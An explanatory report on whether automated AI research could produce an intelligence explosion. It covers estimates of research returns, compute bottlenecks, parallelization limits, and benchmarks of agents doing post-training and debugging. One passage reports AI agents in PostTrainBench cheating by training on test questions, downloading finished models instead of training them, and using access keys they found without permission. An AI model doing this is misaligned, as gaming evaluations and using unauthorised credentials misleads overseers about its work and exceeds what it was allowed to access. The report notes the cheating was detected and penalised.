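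Chan and colleagues get a much steeper path. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of historical estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The ninth doubling ends after about 17 months, when progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The speed of this path depends on the difference between λ and β, which *r* alone does not determine. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with duplicated work, and Jones's model normally keeps λ at or below 1. With the same *r*, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months if λ is 1 and after almost four years if λ is 0.5. The tenfold speed-up in a year and a half therefore requires a large λ as well as an *r* above 1.

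### Why the infinity is not a prediction

If each doubling in Chan and colleagues' model kept taking less time than the last, the whole infinite series would take about 19 months. Software would become infinitely good two months after its progress reached ten times the original pace. Chan and colleagues reject this reading. *r* must eventually drop below 1, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They also point out that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here.

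A model that ends in an impossible infinity may still describe the months before it accurately. A colony of bacteria can double every half hour for most of a day, even though the same equation, continued for a week, would make it outweigh the Earth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes the same point about explosive growth, and is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. Even if the model fits for only a short time, that time may cover a very large range of capability.

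The forecast depends heavily on how much software can improve. If it can become only eight times better, then on Chan and colleagues' numbers, progress would speed up to about 2.2 times its original pace within eleven months and then stall. To reach ten times the original pace, software would have to become more than 300 times better. A skeptic could therefore accept the equation and the numbers but still reject an explosion by showing that the limit is close.

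Definitions add to the confusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Almost everyone can agree that this will not happen to intelligence in general, but this agreement has no bearing on whether years of progress could fit into months.

A few measures could reach infinity harmlessly. Ord's example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some class of tasks, this number would become infinite, but the system's success rate would only reach 100 percent. METR's time horizons, which measure AI ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, behave somewhat similarly. They could shoot up without limit while the system still lacked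 abilities that aren't needed for the tasks.

### The time each generation takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, and each gain immediately speeds up the next. Developers improve models in steps, however, and Ord shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each generation of AI adds the square of its own capability when it builds the next. A system at level 2 builds one at level 6, which builds one at 42, and the next two reach 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each generation takes three months, these four steps take a year. Capability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, it becomes infinite after six weeks, before the first new generation would be complete.

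Ord proves that capability can become infinite in such a stepwise process only under two conditions. First, the generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, as the halving times in Chalmers's speed explosion do. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so they rule out a singularity however large the gain per generation. Second, the gains in capability must add up without limit. Even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition.

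Ord says others have neglected the class of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Smooth models produce such growth only under a narrow range of assumptions. For example, if *A* grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. If generations have a minimum length, however, this kind of growth occurs whenever the gains grow more than proportionally with capability.

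A minimum length for the loop seems very likely. According to Ord, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips takes decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and their improvements would soon run out. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would happen in phases. Capability would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then the growth rate would climb as AI shortened the loop, and growth would settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could not get any shorter. Eventually capability would level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the amplification and the growing difficulty of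 research can later end it.

Progress could still be fast in the middle of the path. Ord stresses that AI research at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers, even if the shape of the curve never changed.

### When research needs chips as well as researchers

So far the only input has been labor, but AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. The effect of a larger workforce then depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to

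**labor^0.55 × compute^0.45**

With ten times the labor and the same chips, progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. If every research project instead needs experiments in fixed proportion to labor, the extra researchers have no chips to test their ideas on, and the pace does not change. In an intermediate case, labor can replace some experiments, but with growing difficulty. The middle row of the table uses a common formula for this case, with the same weights.

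| Can labor replace experiments? | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (the formula above) | 3.5 | 45 | No limit |
| With growing difficulty | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two cases lead to different futures at a thousand times the labor, but at ten times they are close enough that a company measuring its progress might struggle to tell them apart. Studies of today's modest speed-ups are therefore a weak guide to what an enormous automated workforce could do.

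Even in the favorable case, a fixed number of chips makes an explosion harder. Only the labor part of the research input then grows with software quality, so λ in the growth equation shrinks to 0.55 of its value. Progress accelerates only if the returns to the combined input are above about 1.8, instead of 1. Historical estimates of *r* may hide this problem because compute grew along with labor in the years they cover. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that gains attributed to software in such estimates may have depended on more chips.

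More efficient software could loosen the constraint by letting the same chips run more experiments. That helps if small experiments remain informative. But if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the advantage cancels out, because those runs also become more efficient.

The economist Benjamin Jones generalizes the problem to fields from cancer drugs to software design in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

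### Twenty million researchers at once

Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce on its first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That works out to 20 million automated researchers, a figure that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

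Under the growth equation, progress can be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. With λ at 0.5, a workforce a million times as large makes progress a thousand times as fast, so a year's advances take under nine hours. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

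Trammell adds a missing quantity, "parallelization technology," meaning the tools that let many researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an early example. This technology limits how many researchers can contribute at any moment. If it improves at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. The limit also weakens the historical test of *r*, because past software progress can show that additional researchers were productive at the numbers companies employed, but not that millions would be.

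Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can begin with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Like Salvaggio, he worries that copies of one model think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one, especially for its timing, incomplete. A developer could gather some of the missing evidence by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for the same period and finding the point at which extra agents only duplicate work.

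Counting researchers also leaves out how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. This distinction could support either side, since many mediocre automated researchers might achieve much less than their number suggests, while an excellent one might speed up research more than any increase in numbers.

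### Comparing the loop with today's gains

AI companies are still some way from full automation, though it is a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where people and AI systems still share the work, and work out the conditions under which an acceleration can sustain itself without growth in outside inputs.

Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms changes how hard it is to find the next idea, and it also produces more capable models that help with the research. If the two effects together speed up discovery by more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself.

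For example, suppose the first effect is 0.3 percent, the better algorithms make models 0.9 percent more capable, and each percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.6 percent. The second effect is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54 percent. The total is 0.84 percent, so the acceleration fades. If each percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent, the total is 1.02 percent, just enough to sustain the acceleration. Under full automation, the condition for sustained acceleration becomes *r* above 1.

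Cunningham and colleagues then roughly quantify the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. In past data, each additional point on the index has required about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency or training compute. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so 15 percent more efficiency requires about 15 percent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each new point adds at least 15 percent to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

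The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, but meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

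This is the most direct comparison anyone has made between the theory and current practice, but its result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering all stages of development, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of a tripling lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent exceeds it. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have been growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to. They conclude that current feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

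Even if the condition is met once, it may not continue to hold. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts," because AI will be better at improving some algorithms than others. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by only about half. The spurt then ends unless AI can improve the other process too. Some gains also have a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

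The condition also covers only abilities that contribute to AI research. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the wider economy grew at an ordinary pace, as Reed predicts. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

### Loops through chips and money

Most of the omitted factors discussed so far make an explosion less likely, but a model of software alone also leaves out some that make it more likely. Better AI can help design better chips, and it earns money that pays for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output finances further research.

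Feedback loops can sustain each other even when each is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software discovery by 0.8 percent and hardware discovery by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware discovery by 0.8 percent and software discovery by 0.3 percent. Each sector alone falls short of the required 1 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and progress in both accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds the same pattern among competing developers. If they learn from each other's improvements, the field can amplify its own progress even when no single developer can.

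Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In this simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation advances fast enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same model, reports that explosive growth would require automating 13 percent of tasks if automation spread evenly across the economy. Hardware research strongly affects these results because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of other fields.

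The 13 percent marks the point at which growth begins to outpace an exponential, but an economy just past that point could take decades to accelerate noticeably, just as software does when *r* is barely above 1. The loops through hardware and investment also have long generation times because they involve building factories and power plants, so Ord's objection to smooth equations applies especially to them. These loops make an eventual acceleration more plausible but offer less support for one that takes months.

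### From a condition to a date

These models show that the intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. Its mechanism follows without contradiction from explicit assumptions, and researchers can in principle measure most of the quantities involved. The same equations can also describe a feedback loop in which each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the mathematics alone gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

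These models do not give a date. Chan and colleagues' 17 months are counted from full automation, and their equation has no term for when that will happen. The six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation depend on how much research the modelers assume AI has taken over.

Early measurements would not settle the matter either. With λ again at 0.6 and a first doubling that lasts a year, progress accelerates toward infinity if β is 0.55 and gradually slows down if β is 0.65. Yet software becomes a thousand times better after 8.6 years in the first case and 11.7 years in the second, and for the first few years it would be almost impossible to tell the two curves apart with today's noisy measures of capability. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth to infinity. He recommends tracking how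 returns change and how short the generation time can become, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

The companies also hold much of the other missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI developers spend on running AI systems for their own research, although their condition depends on that spending. They ask the companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. They also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both, as a cheap substitute for an expensive experiment.

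## What the history of research shows about diminishing returns and compute

AI companies publish little of the data needed to measure *r*, the returns to research effort, so researchers estimate it from public records. They compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew. Economists made this comparison for farming, medicine and computer chips before anyone made it for AI.

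### Eighteen times as many researchers

The standard work, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Research productivity in a technology is therefore its growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it.

Their best-known series concerns Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, and is the source of the eighteenfold rise that Thorstad cites. By 2014 each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, so research productivity halved about every ten years. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the four economists found similar results in various industries.

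Research productivity is easy to confuse with *r*, but the two look very different in the same series. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, so *r* for chips is about 5. The figure for labor alone would be lower because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in dollars, some of which paid for equipment.

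The eighteenfold rise thus shows that a constant workforce would have made slower and slower progress. An AI company with a constant staff, a constant supply of chips and no help from AI should expect the same. Whether AI could supply enough extra research labor to reverse the slowdown depends on *r* for AI software, which nobody can infer from the history of chip research.

### Estimating r for AI software

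Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly software in each field had improved. They measured input by counting the papers published in the field each year, using the public catalog OpenAlex. They used papers as a proxy for researchers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more.

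The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For language models it is 1.89, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval is entirely above the threshold of 1, and it is above it narrowly.

The intervals also don't account for errors in the paper counts, which Ho and Whitfill do not take at face value. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision, but a count of language papers omits the research that produced it. Their data on output are also weak, because they had only an average rate of software progress. They had to assume that the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

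They therefore tried a second approach, using OpenAI's own growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With the two inputs weighted accordingly, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency for language models improved about threefold a year. These figures give an *r* of roughly 0.96, about half the estimate from counting papers. This approach is also flawed, because OpenAI draws on academic research by people it doesn't employ. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true *r* is higher.

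*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists a 2024 central estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, which is below 1, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. Together, the historical estimates are compatible with either a self-sustaining acceleration or one that fades.

### Seventeen months or twenty-one years

The forecast by Chan and colleagues of a tenfold faster pace uses the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which put *r* at about 1.39. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of software quality, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is

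**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table repeats this sum for other values of *r*, keeping λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. Every row covers nine doublings, which make the software 512 times better.

| *r* | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace of progress afterwards |
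|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | Central estimate for language models | 0.63 times as long | 12 months | 61 times as fast as at the start |
| 1.39 | Averages used by Chan and colleagues | 0.76 times as long | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1 | The threshold | The same | 3.4 years | Unchanged |
| 0.73 | Lower end of the interval for computer vision | 1.43 times as long | 21 years | One twenty-fifth as fast |

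The interval for computer vision includes both 1.39 and 0.73, so the data are compatible with both 17 months and 21 years. At 0.38, the lower end for reinforcement learning, the third doubling alone would take almost nine years.

The 17-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of what the central estimates would mean if they were right. Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial, and a headline that reports the figure without the interval leaves out most of what the data show.

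The two paths would separate soon after full automation. The second doubling would end in the eighth month if *r* is 1.39, and in the eleventh if *r* is 0.73. By the seventeenth month, software would be 512 times better on the first path and about six times better on the second. It would take much longer to tell apart values of *r* close to 1.

### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

The main reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute grew during the years they cover. Some gains credited to research labor may have depended on more chips, and such gains would become rarer if the stock of chips were fixed.

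Some of the best-known innovations do depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that progress has differed with scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimates that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models.

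Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a related problem. Each large increase in hardware let researchers try algorithms at a new scale, and they may have picked the easiest improvements there. If hardware stayed fixed, they would have no new scale to move to. A company would still have today's large clusters, so its progress need not slow to the rate for small models, but it could no longer count on the gains that came from adding hardware.

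Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only pretraining, although developers also improve models through later training and better software for using tools. Gundlach says that his team's study and an earlier Epoch AI study cover innovations only up to the first half of 2023. They therefore miss the reinforcement learning methods behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. A head count may also understate what better models contribute, as the comparison between first-year students and Alec Radford suggests.

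The choice of a figure for software progress can decide the result by itself. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research labor grew about 2.4-fold a year, roughly the growth in staff at AI companies since late 2022, they imply the following values of *r*:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.47 |
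| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the frontier | 1.07 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.28 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.68 |

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures how much this one input matters. In his model, a software-driven explosion requires efficiency and capability to each improve fast enough. He measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the compute that models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, since this determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. His central estimate of the returns is 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

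Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because it describes only the spread of the historical evidence. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains did. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. AI companies could narrow the dispute considerably by publishing the rate of efficiency progress for their own models.

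### Whether researchers can do without more compute

None of these calculations yet accounts for the compute that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI suggests how much that might matter. If compute contributes two thirds of the research input and its quantity stays fixed, only the remaining third grows as AI adds research labor. The effective value of *r* then falls to a third of the estimate, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the top of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

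The cut assumes that compute contributes in proportion to its share of the budget, and that better software does not let researchers get more useful experiments from the same chips. The second assumption fails if small experiments remain informative about the next big model.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of research labor and compute to estimate how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. If compute gets cheaper and companies spend a larger share of their money on it, they are using it in place of researchers. If the share shrinks, they need the two in fairly fixed proportions and are simply paying less for compute.

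Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways. In the first, they measured compute as raw computing power, which has become much cheaper and which companies have bought in enormous quantities. By this measure, labor and compute are substitutes, so a vast automated workforce could keep making progress with the chips it has. In the second, they measured compute as the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that these experiments have become more expensive even as computing power has become cheaper, yet companies have kept paying for them. This suggests that labor and compute are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

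The opposite results come from the same companies and years, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The statistics aren't enough to determine which specification is right, because that depends on how AI research works. Researchers can predict some properties of large models by extrapolating from very small ones, which favors the first specification. But Hugging Face found that some promising small experiments failed at larger scale, which favors the second. The right specification may also differ between kinds of improvement. A quick test can show whether a program runs faster on a chip, whereas the benefit of a new model design may appear only in an expensive run.

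A compute bottleneck might also take effect too late to prevent an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labor and compute are moderately complementary. With fixed compute, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Economists would call that limit a bottleneck, but it would still allow a year of progress at today's pace to happen in twelve days, which easily meets the usual definition of an intelligence explosion. The bottleneck would prevent an explosion only if compute and labor were much stronger complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second specification.

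### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam makes the most prominent recent case for diminishing returns in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, summarizes its main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process, and that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before. He also argues that faster progress will take exponentially more money and compute, and that there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

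According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

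Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. If OpenAI stopped hiring, AI would have to make each of its researchers about 2.3 times as productive every year to replace the growth in staff. A fourfold gain in productivity, which Anthropic's engineers report, would replace about twenty months of that growth. A company can therefore get a great deal of help from AI without speeding up.

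Naam's claim that there is no acceleration has held up less well. Garicano and Imas find that progress has accelerated even as it has become more expensive. In an assessment of Anthropic published six weeks after Naam's essay, METR attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

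A more basic objection is that the shape of a diminishing-returns curve depends on the scales of its axes. AI capability has no natural unit, so whoever draws the curve has to justify the scale before the shape can count as evidence. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, each point takes about 15 percent more training compute or algorithmic efficiency, so gaining five points takes about twice as much and gaining fifty takes roughly a thousand times as much. The index flattens dramatically when plotted against compute, partly because of how the points are spaced.

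Progress over the same years looks different when measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold a year. Compute spending grew more slowly, about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so a graph of task length against spending would show increasing returns. This does not refute Naam, since a task twice as long may not be worth twice as much to a research team. The loop depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research output, which neither the index nor task length measures directly.

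Naam tries to use that scale when he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but in their model each index point raises research productivity by about 9 percent and the threshold is 15 percent, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. If Naam's estimate refers to the same threshold, each point would now add only 1.5 to 3 percent. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would then have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's engineers report a factor of four. Both estimates allow for ideas getting harder to find. They differ mostly because of different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers today.

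## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

Estimates of the loop's strength depend on how much AI helps researchers, and experimenters can test that directly. Some give a research task to an AI agent (a model that runs programs and works through a task by itself) and compare its results with people's. Others give people AI tools and measure how their output changes.

### Training a model in ten hours

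RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, was an early comparison of agents with human experts. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems with time limits and automatic scoring. Newer benchmarks cover more of a research department's work.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, one test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end chip. It had to find the data, choose a method and write the code itself. The paper compared the results with the finished versions that the models' developers had released. Across four models and seven tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, while the developers' versions averaged 51.1 percent.

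Part of that gain was superficial, because raw models often fail by answering in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples, without any training, the average rose to 18.1 percent.

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for newer agents on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The table compares the version trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the official version.

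| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Official version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Grade-school math | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition math | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The agent closed 79 percent of the gap between the raw and official versions of this model. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36 percent, though that figure is an average over all four models.

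Each side of the comparison had an advantage. Official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, far more than the agents had. But the agents trained a separate version of the model for each test, whereas developers want a single model that does everything reasonably well. An agent's win at function calling therefore shows that it can optimize for a narrow target, which is useful in AI research but easier than building a good general assistant.

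Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data with access keys they found and had no permission to use. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect cheating and gave the offending runs the raw model's score. Because undetected cheating looks like progress, an automated laboratory would need similar checks.

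OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage of training. The agent must train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on one chip. The best human solution cuts the training time by 72 percent. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success on this small setup does not show that a model can design and run pretraining at full scale.

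The company also asked its models to find and fix 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78 percent, the equivalent of 32 bugs, which is below the level that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Bugs waste computing power and delay results, so a model this good at fixing them could noticeably speed up research. But people would still have to fix the rest. If all the bugs took people equally long and Astra fixed its 32 instantly, debugging would go about 4.6 times as fast, or less if the unsolved bugs were the slow ones. The test also includes only bugs that people eventually solved, so it can't measure whether AI would solve bugs that people would not.

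### Time horizons

Every benchmark has its own scale, which makes it hard to combine them into a trend. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring all tasks in the same unit, the time that a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The curve can take the form

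**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)**

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on a third of the tasks that are twice as long as its horizon, and it reaches 80 percent success only on tasks a quarter as long.

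An agent with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score them. The people METR times are new to each task, so their two hours are comparable to a new hire's, and someone who already knows the project would be faster.

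The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days if the count starts in 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month in about 15 months. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

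In a self-sustaining acceleration, the doubling time would keep shrinking. The drop from seven months to 131 days fits this pattern, but better training methods and bigger budgets could have caused it even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research.

Some of the drop may also come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. It finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. A model that improved at a constant pace would therefore appear to advance quickly from two-minute to 30-minute tasks and then slow down. The best models moved through roughly this two-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend line that starts in 2023 may make progress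 look faster than it was.

The human times are another weak point, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace. The growth rate is therefore better established than any single model's horizon.

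### Research without an answer key

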